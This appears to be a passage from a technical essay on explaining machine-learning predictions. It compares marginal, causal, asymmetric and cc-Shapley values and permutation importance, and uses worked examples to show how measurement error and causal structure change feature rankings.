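Heskes and colleagues use a simpler predictor to show how the shares depend on the causal graph. It predicts how many bikes people will rent. X₁ is the season on a numerical scale, and X₂ is the temperature. Both features have mean zero, and the expected temperature in season x₁ is αx₁. The predictor ignores season and returns βx₂.

Take α = 0.8, β = 1, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, which describes a warm season and a day that is cool for the season but warm for the year. Fixing season alone gives an expected prediction of 0.8, and fixing temperature, with or without season, gives 0.5. If season comes first, it gets 0.8 and temperature gets −0.3. If temperature comes first, it gets 0.5 and nothing is left for season. Three patterns of shares can result:

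| Pattern | Share of X₁ | Share of X₂ | With these numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect only | 0 | βx₂ | (0, 0.5) |
| Indirect effect split evenly | ½αβx₁ | βx₂ − ½αβx₁ | (0.4, 0.1) |
| All indirect credit to the root cause | αβx₁ | βx₂ − αβx₁ | (0.8, −0.3) |

A root cause is the first cause in a causal chain. The pattern depends on the method and on why the two features are correlated. The last column of the next table counts only orders in which causes come before their effects.

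| Causal graph | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Causal, causes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ causes X₂ | (0, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.1) | (0.8, −0.3) |
| X₂ causes X₁ | (0, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.1) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| A hidden variable causes both | (0, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.1) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Each causes the other | (0, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.1) |

Bike rental belongs in the top row. For the second row, Heskes and colleagues suggest a model of hotel occupancy that uses the season but not the temperature. Heating the town would not change the season, so temperature gets no credit. They use obesity, sleep apnoea (interrupted breathing during sleep) and hours of sleep for the bottom two rows. A shared genetic cause might explain the correlation between obesity and apnoea, or each condition might worsen the other.

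All four graphs produce the same joint distribution of X₁ and X₂. The marginal and conditional columns are constant because both methods use only that distribution.

One complaint about conditional expectations is that they credit a feature the predictor does not use. Causal Shapley values can also credit an unused feature, but only where changing it would change the prediction. In the table, season gets 0.4 because a warmer season brings warmer days. Conditional expectations give X₁ the same 0.4 when a hidden variable causes both features, even though intervening on X₁ would not change the prediction in that case.

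Heskes and colleagues compared marginal and causal values for a tree-based model trained on bike rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. The model's inputs were the date, the season and four weather variables. On both 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 degrees Celsius, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals, respectively. The marginal values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. The causal values also attributed them partly to season, and differed between the two days because 13 degrees is cool for early October and warm for December.

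Measurement error would not change the shares in the tables, because the predictor is linear. The shares would then add up to the average prediction for a day with these true values, which can differ from the prediction for the recorded values.

When the predictor uses a threshold, measurement error changes the shares themselves. Suppose the predictor returns 1 when recorded temperature is above 0. Let season and temperature both be normally distributed with variance 1, and let season cause temperature as before. Without error, the causal shares of season and temperature are 0.20 and 0.30. If the thermometer's error has standard deviation 1, they fall to 0.13 and 0.06. Season now has the larger share, though other factors can also reverse the order.

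### Explaining the algorithm or the world

Heskes and colleagues object that marginal values ignore root causes. If a genetic marker affects a patient's predicted risk only through blood pressure and cholesterol, its marginal value is zero, however strong the effect. They say that people do not attribute causes this way, and they cite norm theory from psychology, which holds that people explain an event by comparing it with a more normal alternative. For a December day, the normal alternative is a colder December day, but marginal values compare it with the whole year.

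Those who side with Janzing and colleagues reply that the explanation should be of the algorithm itself. The bike model's temperature input was nearly the same on both days, and so was its effect on the prediction. Knowing that Decembers are usually colder doesn't help an engineer understand why the program returned 6,241, unless the program uses the date to account for that pattern.

Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, distinguishes explaining a model from explaining the system that produces its data, and argues that each value function correctly answers a different question. He recommends marginal values for finding out what a model has learned, and interventional values for scientific discovery or for planning what to change.

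Watson's guidance is harder to apply to audits. To study COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending, he fitted a model to its violence scores using age, sex, race, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony. For the causal values, he assumed that age, sex and race affect the other two inputs. Race got a larger share under causal values than under marginal values, which miss any effect that runs through prior offences. Watson nevertheless prefers marginal values here because, he argues, auditors examine what the algorithm has learned. Marginal values suit an auditor who asks whether the program uses the race column, but an auditor who asks whether Black defendants get higher scores because of their longer records needs the indirect effect too.

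Much of the dispute disappears once the graph has separate nodes for features and measurements. Both value functions are then well defined for the same predictor, and an analyst can report either or both. Heskes and colleagues also did not test their explanations on users and say that such studies are still needed, which weakens the appeal to psychology. Even if people do prefer root causes, that would not settle whether a particular person wants to know how the prediction depends on their recorded data or on their actual circumstances.

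### Putting causes first

In the season example, causal Shapley values average over two orders, one of which fixes temperature before season. Frye, Rowat and Feige argue in *Asymmetric Shapley values* that an analyst who knows the causal order should be free to use it. The usual Shapley symmetry axiom gives equal shares to features that contribute equally to every set. If one feature fully determines another, the two carry the same information, so symmetry requires an equal split even when the analyst would rather credit the cause. Asymmetric Shapley values drop this axiom and allow unequal weights on the orders. The analyst usually counts only the orders that place known causes before their effects.

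The method can work with very little causal knowledge. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and required only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features. Sex had a small share under the symmetric methods and the largest share under the asymmetric one. Sex helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, so it gets credit for them when it comes first.

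Fixing the features in the reverse order tests for discrimination. In a college admissions model, gender may affect which department people apply to, and departments may differ in how competitive they are. An auditor who considers this indirect influence on admission fair can fix the department first and then gender. Gender's share will include only the influence that does not pass through the choice of department.

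Frye and colleagues use conditional expectations, however, so the order of the features is the only causal information in their method. This works when the first features are root causes and no hidden variable affects both them and their effects, because observing such a feature then has the same consequences as setting it. It fails when a hidden variable causes both features. In that case the asymmetric conditional shares are (0.4, 0.1), although setting X₁ would leave the prediction unchanged. Replacing the conditional expectation with a do-intervention corrects this and gives the values in the last column of the table of causal graphs.

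Heskes and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies to both versions. In the earlier example, the predictor returns 1 when two fair coins differ (XOR). Fixing either coin alone leaves the average prediction at ½. If the coins differ, each contributes nothing when it comes first and ½ when it comes second, so each gets ¼. If the analyst then draws an arrow from the first coin to the second with a strength of zero, the data and the predictor stay the same, and the symmetric methods still give ¼ each. But the asymmetric shares change to 0 for the first coin and ½ for the second.

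Small neural networks trained on XOR data, with links of varying strength between the two inputs, showed the same jump. The symmetric causal shares approached equality smoothly as the link weakened.

This is a serious problem for an analyst who is unsure whether an arrow exists, because the explanation depends on a link that may have no effect. It matters less when time determines the causal order, as with age and education. Heskes and colleagues acknowledge that asymmetric values may be preferable in such cases, and cite psychological theories that people tend to credit the root cause in a chain of events.

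### Following the graph with gradients

Shapley methods based on causal graphs cannot handle thousands of features, even when researchers approximate the calculation by sampling, because there are too many subsets of features. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) avoids subsets by extending integrated gradients, which works for any predictor with a computable slope, such as a neural network.

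Integrated gradients starts from a baseline input, often all zeros, and moves to the actual input in many small steps. At each step it multiplies the slope of the prediction in each feature by that feature's movement. Each feature's share is the sum of its products over all the steps, and the shares add up to the difference between the predictions for the baseline and the actual input. The causal version also uses a fitted surrogate model that predicts every feature from its causes in the graph. It credits the causes with the movement that the surrogate predicts and the feature itself with the remainder.

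In the season example with a baseline of zero, season moves from 0 to 1, so temperature is predicted to rise by 0.8. It actually rises by 0.5, which leaves a remainder of −0.3. The shares are therefore 0.8 for season and −0.3 for temperature, the same as when only the order with season first counts. The method needs the graph and the surrogate, but not a full probability distribution to sample from.

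Michiels and colleagues tested the method in three settings:

- **Simulated features.** They generated 100 to 1,000 features from a known causal model and ranked them by the true effect of setting each one. For features with no causes of their own, the new method's rankings matched the true ones almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values came close behind but took hours where the new method took minutes.
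- **Simulated gene expression.** A network predicted how far a simulated cell had developed from the activity of more than 2,000 genes. The method had to find the transcription factors (genes that regulate other genes) that drove the simulation. On a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one 100, it scored about 98, better than any method that ignores the graph. The Shapley methods that account for dependence were too slow to include.
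- **Real blood cells.** A network predicted from 6,941 genes whether a cell had received interferon-β, a protein that triggers an immune response. The new method ranked the regulators that respond to it much higher than two standard methods did.

The speed advantage is clear, but the accuracy comparison in the first test is less so. The test used only ten sampled orders to estimate causal Shapley values, and four for the largest problems, so part of the small gap may be sampling noise. Scoring methods on root causes also favours one that concentrates credit on them, although the new method still led when all features counted.

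The blood-cell test is weaker evidence because nobody knows the true causal graph. Michiels and colleagues took their graph from a database of known gene interactions and used a second network, inferred partly from the data, to identify the responsive regulators. They then checked whether these regulators ranked above all other genes. A method that tends to rank regulators of any kind highly would do well on this test. The new method did worse on another measure. Of its top ten genes, 34–52% had changed their activity significantly in response to the protein, depending on cell type, compared with 94–100% for the standard methods. They attribute this to the new method's preference for upstream regulators, whose own activity often changes little. That is plausible, but it means that other methods are better for finding the most affected genes.

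Some errors in the graph do more harm than others. Removing a quarter of the links among the driving genes in the simulated cells lowered the score from 98 to 93. Reversing a quarter of them lowered it to 79, and reversing three quarters lowered it to 51. Adding false links had little effect, probably because the surrogate learned to give them almost no weight. The standard surrogate also adds up the effects of separate causes, so it misallocates credit when causes interact. Omitting a cause from the graph is worse. In one test of simulated features, leaving out one of two causes raised the typical error in the indirect effects from about 29% to between 74% and 79%. A better surrogate could handle interactions, but no surrogate can recover a hidden common cause, whose influence is counted in the direct effects of the features it acts on.

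Measurement error is a further problem, and the tests do not isolate its effect. The method treats recorded gene activity as the true activity, but single-cell sequencing misses many genes that a cell expresses. Noise in a recorded cause weakens the link that the surrogate learns. In a linear system with a single cause, a measurement reliability of 0.5 would halve both the link and the cause's indirect credit.

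### When the two interventions agree

For some predictors and graphs, setting the record to a given value and setting the true feature to that value lead to the same average prediction. Three conditions together are enough:

- No true feature causes another, either directly or through some other variable, including the target.
- Each measurement depends on only one true feature.
- The measurements have no error, or the predictor is linear and the error averages zero at every true value.

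Under the first condition, changing the features in T leaves the features in R at their usual distribution. The features in R may still be correlated with those in T through hidden common causes. Heskes and colleagues prove that causal Shapley values equal marginal ones when all dependence among the features comes from such causes. Under the second condition, the records of R also stay unchanged.

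The two interventions now differ only in the records of T, which equal x_T under a measurement intervention and x_T + E_T under a feature intervention. These are identical when there is no error. With error, a linear predictor that gives weight α to one of these records adds α(x + E) to the prediction, which averages αx when E averages zero. This holds even if the errors are correlated, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

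If the predictor is nonlinear, setting the true feature can give a different average prediction from setting the record, and sometimes a different effect. If f(m) = m² and the error has a fixed variance σ², setting the true feature to x gives an average prediction of x² + σ². The added σ² is the same for every x, so the effect of moving from 1 to 2 is still 3. If f(m) = m³ and the error is also symmetric, the average is x³ + 3σ²x. With σ = 1, moving the record from 1 to 2 raises the prediction by 7, while moving the true feature from 1 to 2 raises the average prediction by 10.

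The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The two interventions can still have the same effect when one feature influences another, provided the predictor does not use the records of any features influenced. A bike model that used season alone would respond identically to both interventions on season, even though a change of season also changes the temperature. The lender's model is linear and its errors average zero, but it uses recorded savings, and higher income raises savings, so the two interventions on income can have different effects.

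## How noise reverses a ranking

In the lender's example with weights of 1/3, income and savings tied for edits to the file. With slightly different numbers, savings rank first for edits to the file, while income ranks first for changes in the applicant's life. The numbers in the constructed example below are calculated from its assumptions.

### Weight moves to the cleaner record

Let X₁ be real income and X₂ real savings, both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Income affects savings through X₂ = bX₁ + other causes, with b = 0.8. The repayment score Y equals real income, so savings have no effect on it. The file records savings exactly, as M₂ = X₂, but records income as M₁ = X₁ + E, where E is a classical error with variance s. The reliability of the income record is therefore 1/(1 + s).

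The best linear predictor w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ leaves an error that is uncorrelated with each input, because otherwise a small change in one of the weights would reduce the error further. This condition gives one equation for each input:

1 = w₁(1 + s) + w₂b

b = w₁b + w₂

The second equation can be rearranged as w₂ = b(1 − w₁), so savings gain 0.8 units of weight for every unit that recorded income loses. Substituting this into the first equation gives

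w₁ = (1 − b²) / (1 + s − b²)

w₂ = bs / (1 + s − b²)

With an exact income record (s = 0), the weights are 1 for income and 0 for savings. With s = 1, they are 0.36/1.36 = 0.265 for income and 0.8/1.36 = 0.588 for savings. Attenuation alone would reduce income's weight to 0.5, its weight when it is the only input. It falls further, to 0.265, because some of the weight shifts to savings.

This shift makes the predictor more accurate. At s = 1, the average squared error is 0.50 with recorded income alone, 0.36 with savings alone and 0.26 with both. If all the variables are normally distributed, no nonlinear predictor can have a lower average squared error than this linear one, so a neural network trained on enough files would learn roughly the same two weights.

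### The range of noise where the rankings disagree

At s = 1, adding one unit to a recorded value raises the prediction by 0.265 for income and 0.588 for savings. One more unit of real income raises recorded income by 1 and recorded savings by 0.8, so the prediction rises by 0.265 + 0.8 × 0.588 = 0.735. One more unit of real savings raises the prediction by 0.588, since savings do not affect income. The effects on repayment itself are 1 for real income and 0 for real savings.

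Savings rank above income in the ranking by records when bs exceeds 1 − b², which means s > 0.45. Income ranks above savings in the ranking by true features as long as w₁ + bw₂ exceeds w₂, which means s < (1 + b)/b = 2.25. The two rankings therefore disagree for any error variance between 0.45 and 2.25, or equivalently any reliability between 0.31 and 0.69.

At the lower limit, the income record becomes too noisy to keep the larger weight. The upper limit exists because a predictor with a nearly useless income record relies almost entirely on savings for information about income. As s grows, w₁ approaches 0 and w₂ approaches 0.8. A unit of real income then adds 0.8 units of savings and raises the prediction by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while a unit of real savings raises it by 0.8. Both interventions therefore rank savings first when s exceeds 2.25, although savings have no effect on repayment. Agreement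 between the two rankings does not show that they also describe the target.

The limits depend on how closely savings follow income. The upper limit is above 2 for any b between 0 and 1, so a reliability of one third is always enough to keep income first in the ranking by true features with this causal graph. The lower limit has no such floor, and with b = 0.95, an error variance of just over 0.10 is enough to put savings first in the ranking by records.

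If the savings record also has an independent error, of variance s₂, the ranking by records reverses only when the income record's error variance exceeds 0.45 + 1.25s₂. Two equally noisy records can never meet that condition, so income keeps the larger weight.

A one-unit edit is smaller relative to the spread of a noisy record, which varies more. One might therefore compare edits of one standard deviation instead. Recorded income has a standard deviation of √(1 + s), so at s = 1 such an edit changes the prediction by 0.374 for income and 0.588 for savings. On this scale the lower limit rises from 0.45 to 0.5625. The upper limit stays at 2.25 because both true features have a standard deviation of 1.

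The value 0.5625 corresponds to a reliability of 0.64, or b². At that point, recorded income and savings each have a correlation of 0.8 with repayment. With more noise, savings are the better single predictor of repayment and also get the larger weight per standard deviation.

### The same files under other causal stories

A correlation of 0.8 between income and savings could also arise if savings cause income, perhaps because people with savings can afford to train for better-paid work. Then X₁ = 0.8X₂ + other causes. The variances and correlations are the same as before, so training produces the same weights. But real income now affects only its own record, so a unit of it raises the prediction by 0.265. A unit of real savings raises the prediction by 0.588 directly and by 0.8 × 0.265 through income, or 0.800 in total. The same unit also raises repayment by 0.8.

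If a common cause such as parental wealth accounts for the whole correlation, neither feature affects the other, and the two interventions have the same average effect on the prediction.

The table gives the effect of one more unit of income, followed by the effect of one more unit of savings.

| Causal story | Error variance s | Record changed: effect on f(M) | True feature changed: effect on f(M) | True feature changed: effect on Y |
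|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income causes savings | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Income causes savings | 0.2 | 0.643, 0.286 | 0.871, 0.286 | 1, 0 |
| Income causes savings | 1 | 0.265, 0.588 | 0.735, 0.588 | 1, 0 |
| Income causes savings | 3 | 0.107, 0.714 | 0.679, 0.714 | 1, 0 |
| Savings cause income | 0.2 | 0.643, 0.286 | 0.643, 0.800 | 1, 0.8 |
| Savings cause income | 1 | 0.265, 0.588 | 0.265, 0.800 | 1, 0.8 |
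| A common cause only | 1 | 0.265, 0.588 | 0.265, 0.588 | 1, 0 |

At a given noise level, changing a record has the same effect in every causal story, as Janzing and colleagues' argument implies. The effect of changing a true feature depends on both the noise and the causal story. When savings cause income, the rankings disagree at lower noise and in the opposite direction. For s between 0.09 and 0.45, income ranks first when records are changed, and savings rank first when true features are changed.

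Suppose that income causes savings and that the lender replaces self-reported income with payroll data, which cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.2. After retraining, the weight on income rises from 0.265 to 0.643 and the weight on savings falls from 0.588 to 0.286. A report based on edits to the file would have ranked savings first before the switch and income first after it. Someone comparing the two reports might conclude that savings had become less important to whether people repay, although nothing about the borrowers has changed. The ranking changed because the predictor was retrained on more accurate income data.

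Changing the true features has the same problem, since those effects also change, from 0.735 and 0.588 to 0.871 and 0.286. Only the effects on repayment stay the same, at 1 and 0. If the lender improves the records but keeps the old predictor, the weights do not change, and neither do the effects of the two interventions on the prediction.

### The same shift in published regressions

This shift is a known source of false findings in psychology and epidemiology, where researchers often treat a regression weight as evidence of an effect. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) examines claims that one psychological measure helps predict an outcome even after controlling for a related measure. Such claims usually rest on a regression that includes both measures but doesn't account for their unreliability. In simulations and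 a mathematical analysis, the false positive rate approached 100% in some cases and was highest with large samples and moderate reliability.

The lender's example helps explain both conditions. The weight of 0.588 on savings is correct for prediction, so more files only make it more certain that it is not zero. As for moderate reliability, suppose both records have the same error variance s. The weight on savings is then 0.8s / ((1 + s)² − 0.64). It is zero when both records are perfect, peaks at 0.25 when s = 0.6 (a reliability of about 0.63), and falls back towards zero as both records become mostly noise.

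The simulations in *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect* vary the reliability of each variable separately. A variable with no effect is most likely to look important when its own record is reliable and the record of the confounder (the variable that the analyst is trying to adjust for) is not. In the lender's example, savings are recorded reliably and income, the confounder, is not. The paper proposes testing the observed weight against the weight that noise alone would produce, instead of against zero. An analyst can calculate that expected weight if they can estimate the confounder's reliability. For the lender, a weight of 0.588 on savings is what one should expect if savings have no effect.

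When both variables have real effects, noise can reverse their order. Evangelopoulos, Katsouyanni and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the short-term effects of air pollution on health*, simulated four years of daily deaths that depended on people's exposure to fine particles and nitrogen dioxide. An increase of 10 units raised deaths by 0.54% for particles and by 0.60% for nitrogen dioxide. They then replaced the true exposures with values containing errors, modeled on the difference between outdoor concentrations and what people breathe in from outdoor sources. When the pollutants were moderately correlated and the error was small for particles but large for nitrogen dioxide, the regression gave average estimates of 0.65% and 0.31%. Particles appeared about twice as harmful per unit as nitrogen dioxide, although they were slightly less harmful.

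Evangelopoulos and colleagues call this "effect transfer". It also appeared when only nitrogen dioxide affected deaths, but it was small. In the European scenarios, the estimated effect was 0.04% for the harmless particles and 0.44% for nitrogen dioxide. In the constructed example, the shift vanishes when the features are uncorrelated, but in their simulations the size of the correlation (0.25, 0.5 or 0.75) made little difference to the bias. This mismatch may be partly because they allowed the errors in the two pollutants to be correlated.

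The risk also varies between pairs of pollutants. In *A simulation study to quantify the impacts of exposure measurement error*, one pollutant raised health risks by 5% and a second had no effect. Without measurement error, the second produced a false positive about 5% of the time, as expected in a standard test. With error in both, the false positive rate rose substantially when the harmful pollutant was carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides or elemental carbon, but false positives were less likely when it was fine particles, sulphate or ozone. The first three come largely from traffic and vary from street to street, so monitors probably measure people's exposure to them less accurately.

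### Permutation importance

Users of machine learning rarely look at regression weights. One of the most common ways to rank inputs is permutation importance. An analyst shuffles one column of data that the predictor was not trained on, runs the predictor again, and notes how much its error increases. Shuffling the income column, for example, gives each applicant someone else's recorded income but does not change their real income. Shuffling is therefore a measurement intervention with a randomly chosen value. Of the three questions about a variable, it comes closest to answering the first, which is how the prediction responds to a different entry in the file.

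*Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (Bladen, Cutler and Wisler, 2025) shows that the connection is exact for linear models. If a column has weight w, replacing its value m with another case's value m′ changes the prediction by w(m′ − m). The average square of this change is 2w²Var(M), and the mean squared error increases by the same amount. The square root of permutation importance is therefore √2 times the column's standard deviation times the size of its weight. The derivation assumes that the inputs contain no measurement error, but it also holds for the best linear predictor from noisy records, because that predictor's error is uncorrelated with every record.

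For the lender's model, the increases in squared error are as follows.

| Error variance s | Shuffle recorded income | Shuffle recorded savings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

The order switches at s = 0.5625, the same point as for edits of one standard deviation. Permutation importance doesn't measure effects on the target, even though it uses the real target to calculate the error. In the savings column, importance reaches 0.69, although savings have no effect on repayment.

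Another common method removes an input, retrains the predictor and measures how much the error increases. Bladen and colleagues describe this as a measure of whether a model needs the variable, whereas permutation measures how sensitive an existing model is to it. After retraining, correlated inputs can take the place of the missing one. With s = 1, removing income from the lender's model raises squared error by 0.10 and removing savings raises it by 0.24, so this method also ranks savings first. With a perfect income record, removing savings does not raise the error, but removing income raises it by only 0.36, because savings can replace most of the information in income.

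Whether savings deserve a high rank depends on what the ranking is for. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that giving a proxy some credit is not in itself an error. If the lender wants to know which columns it could rely on when others are missing, savings should rank high. But that rank would not justify advising applicants to save more.

The exact results above are for linear models. In a simulation with ten features, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that permutation importance recovers the right order for linear models however strongly the features are correlated, but can be very misleading for random forests and neural networks. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which splits the data on one variable at a time. Bladen and colleagues explain that when two correlated variables have effects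 in the same direction, each partly stands in for the other, so both look like strong candidates for early splits and the forest tends to overstate their importance. A high rank for savings in a forest could therefore come partly from noise in the income record and partly from how the forest was built.

A 2026 preprint, *Effect of Features Burdened with Classical Error, Misclassifications, Berkson Error*, tests how measurement error affects permutation importance in generalized linear models, support vector machines, random forests, boosted trees (XGBoost) and small neural networks. It simulates regression and classification tasks at various levels of error. It tunes each model's settings separately for each dataset, so that poor tuning is not mistaken for an effect of the noise.

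The preprint covers four types of error: classical error, wrong category labels, Berkson error (the true value varies around the recorded one), and the related practice of giving each case its group's average. A lender does the last of these if it records the average income for an applicant's occupation. Suppose that, in the constructed example, occupation accounts for half of the variance in real income and affects savings only through income. Recorded income then gets a weight of 0.529, compared with 0.265 under classical error of the same reliability, because an average needs no further shrinking. Savings still get 0.588. The permutation scores are also unchanged, at 0.28 for income and 0.69 for savings, because the averages vary less than the noisy records did.

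According to the preprint's abstract, error generally reduced accuracy and could significantly change the ranking and estimated contribution of the most predictive features, in ways that differed by error type and model. This supports the view that the reversal also occurs in nonlinear models. However, the evidence is qualitative and comes from simulated data, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed. It also doesn't show how often rankings change at the error levels found in real records.

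The preprint recommends that analysts diagnose and correct measurement error before concluding which variables are relevant. That is sound advice for studying what drives repayment. But if the goal is to explain a predictor already in use, a corrected ranking would describe a different predictor, one trained on cleaner files. If the lender's current model gives savings more than twice the weight of income, an accurate account of how it responds to its inputs has to include that.

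## When one measurement reflects several features

A single record often mixes several features. A weighbridge records the combined weight of a lorry and its load. To find the load, a clerk subtracts the lorry's empty weight, which comes from a second record. If someone raises the recorded empty weight by a tonne, the calculated load falls by a tonne, although the lorry and its load have not changed. If the haulier puts the same load on a lorry that is a tonne heavier, both records rise by a tonne and the calculated load stays the same.

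Let X₁ be the load, which is the signal of interest, and X₂ the empty weight, which acts as a disturbance. The two records are

M₁ = X₁ + X₂

M₂ = X₂

The target is the load itself, so the best predictor is f(M) = M₁ − M₂. The measurement intervention do(M₂ = m) lowers the prediction by 1 for each unit increase in m. The feature intervention do(X₂ = x) leaves the prediction unchanged because its effects through M₁ and M₂ cancel (1 − 1 = 0).

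Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) use the same pair of equations in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. They also give a medical example, in which a model that detects epilepsy from activity in one brain region may do better if it also uses a noise probe from an unaffected region.

The second record, M₂, is a suppressor. If heavy lorries carry the same loads as light ones, the empty weight alone does not help predict the load, but it does help when combined with M₁. If the load and the empty weight each have variance 1, the best linear predictor using M₁ alone has an average squared error of 0.5, and adding M₂ reduces the error to zero.

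M₂ helps because M₁ is a collider, a variable with two or more causes in the graph. Load and empty weight are unrelated across all lorries, but among lorries with a combined weight of 20 tonnes, those that weigh more when empty must have lighter loads. The empty weight therefore becomes informative about the load once the predictor has the total.

### Weights and activation patterns

In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues warned brain-imaging researchers against reading a linear model's weights as a map of where the signal is. In the weighbridge example the weights are 1 and −1, which suggests that the two records matter equally, although only one of them reflects the load.

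Their remedy was to convert the weights into an activation pattern. The weights belong to a backward model, which combines the records to recover the signal. The pattern belongs to a forward model, which describes how the records vary with the recovered signal. For a predictor with a single output, the pattern value of record j is

aⱼ = Cov(Mⱼ, f(M)) / Var(f(M))

With several outputs, the formula becomes A = Σ_M W Σ_f⁻¹, where W is the weight matrix, Σ_M is the covariance matrix of the records, and Σ_f is the covariance matrix of the outputs.

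In the weighbridge example, f(M) equals the load. Its covariance with M₁ is the variance of the load, and its covariance with M₂ is zero. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), while the weights are (1, −1). When one lorry's predicted load is a tonne higher than another's, on average its total weight is also a tonne higher and its empty weight is the same.

Each weight gives the effect of editing one record. The pattern gives an association, so in general it doesn't predict the result of an intervention. Here its value of 0 for M₂ matches the effect of using a heavier lorry, but only because the records are exact.

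### A glucose test after breakfast

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test, against the doctor's instructions. Measured glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate eaten at breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is noise with variance 100. Breakfasts average 60 units with a variance of 625, and 15% of patients have diabetes, whatever they eat. Glucose is a collider, because diabetes and breakfast both raise it.

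If the file contains the exact breakfast, a predictor can subtract its effect. The remainder, G − 0.4C, follows a normal distribution with variance 100 and a mean of 85 without diabetes or 125 with it. Writing r for the remainder, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

[(r − 85)² − (r − 125)²] / 200 = 0.4(r − 105)

By Bayes' rule, adding the log-odds of diabetes before the test, ln(0.15/0.85) = −1.73, gives the log-odds after it:

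log-odds = 0.4G − 0.16C − 43.7

One more unit in the breakfast record lowers the log-odds by 0.16. One more unit of real breakfast also raises glucose by 0.4, which adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the net effect is zero.

Martin and Haufe's example has no reporting error, but people often misremember what they ate. Suppose the file contains a reported breakfast B = C + E, where the error E is normally distributed with mean zero and variance 625, and is independent of everything else. The report then has a reliability of 0.5, and the slopes change as follows:

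1. Given the report, the expected breakfast is 60 + 0.5(B − 60), with a remaining variance of 312.5.
2. This uncertainty adds 0.4² × 312.5 = 50 to the variance of glucose, which rises from 100 to 150.
3. The slope for glucose is now 40/150 = 0.267.
4. Each reported unit raises the expected glucose by only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the slope for the report is −0.267 × 0.2 = −0.053.

An extra unit of real breakfast now raises the predicted log-odds by 0.267 × 0.4 − 0.053 = 0.053, while adding a unit only to the report lowers them by the same amount. The predictor treats only half of each reported unit as food that the patient actually ate, so it treats part of the extra glucose as a sign of diabetes.

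The table shows the predicted probability of diabetes before and after each change for a patient with a glucose of 130 and a recorded breakfast of 60.

| Change | Breakfast recorded exactly | Breakfast reported with error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 19% |
| Record raised by 25, nothing else changed | 0.5% | 6% |
| Patient eats 25 more, and both records follow | 21% | 47% |

If the report has reliability ρ, one more reported unit changes the log-odds by −0.16ρ/(2 − ρ), and one more real unit changes them by 0.16(1 − ρ)/(2 − ρ). These effects have opposite signs for every reliability between 0 and 1, so the disagreement doesn't depend on the particular error variance. They are equal in size only when the reliability is 0.5.

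The activation pattern shows neither effect. The covariance between the reported breakfast and the predicted log-odds is 0.267 × 0.4 × 625 − 0.053 × 1,250 = 0, so the report's pattern value is zero, as it was without measurement error. The log-odds rise with the real breakfast, but the file doesn't contain that variable.

### Setting the context and observing the feature

Martin and Haufe are mainly concerned with what people learn about diabetes from such an explanation. For a patient with a glucose of 140 and an exactly recorded breakfast of 85, the predicted probability is 0.21, which is 0.06 above the average of 0.15. The probability would be 0.61 given glucose alone and would stay at 0.15 given breakfast alone. Shapley values with conditional expectations therefore give glucose a share of 0.26 and breakfast a share of −0.20. A reader could take the negative share to mean that a large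 breakfast protects against diabetes.

In their alternative, causal-context Shapley or cc-Shapley, the features already fixed form a context T, and each step of the calculation contributes

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(X_T)] − E[Y | do(X_T)]

with the usual Shapley weights on the contexts. The analyst sets the context by intervention but only observes the feature of interest. If someone sets glucose to 140, for instance with an infusion, the value is no longer evidence of diabetes or of breakfast. Observing the breakfast then leaves the probability of diabetes at 0.15, so breakfast contributes zero in both orders. Glucose keeps its 0.26, because breakfast has no causes in this model, and setting it has the same consequences as observing it.

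The two cc-Shapley values add up to 0.26, but the prediction is only 0.06 above average. Martin and Haufe accept this mismatch because treating the feature and its context differently removes the false association. They also prove that in any causal graph without hidden common causes, a feature gets a value of zero if the graph implies that it is independent of the target.

cc-Shapley measures what a feature reveals about Y while other features are held at set values. This differs from how either intervention changes the prediction, and from how a real breakfast affects diabetes. In its recommended form, cc-Shapley refers to the best possible predictor rather than the one a clinic runs, so two clinics whose models gave breakfast very different weights would get identical cc-Shapley values from the same population.

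A comparison with causal Shapley values, which intervene on every fixed feature and track how the prediction changes, shows this difference. The same patient's prediction is 6 above average on the log-odds scale. If the analyst fixes breakfast first, it contributes 0, because glucose responds and offsets breakfast's direct effect. If she has already fixed glucose, breakfast contributes −0.16 × 25 = −4. Breakfast's causal Shapley value is the average of the two, −2, and glucose gets the remaining 8.

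Martin and Haufe regard the negative value for breakfast as false. It is false about diabetes, but it correctly describes how the predictor responds when breakfast rises and glucose can't. It also shows that a feature's causal Shapley value can differ from the total effect of changing that feature, which is zero for breakfast. The asymmetric method, which counts only the order with breakfast first, gives breakfast 0 and glucose 6. Martin and Haufe agree that this method works here, but object that it treats chains inconsistently. It credits X when X affects Y through M, but gives X nothing when Y affects X through M, because it then fixes M first, even though X is informative about Y in both cases.

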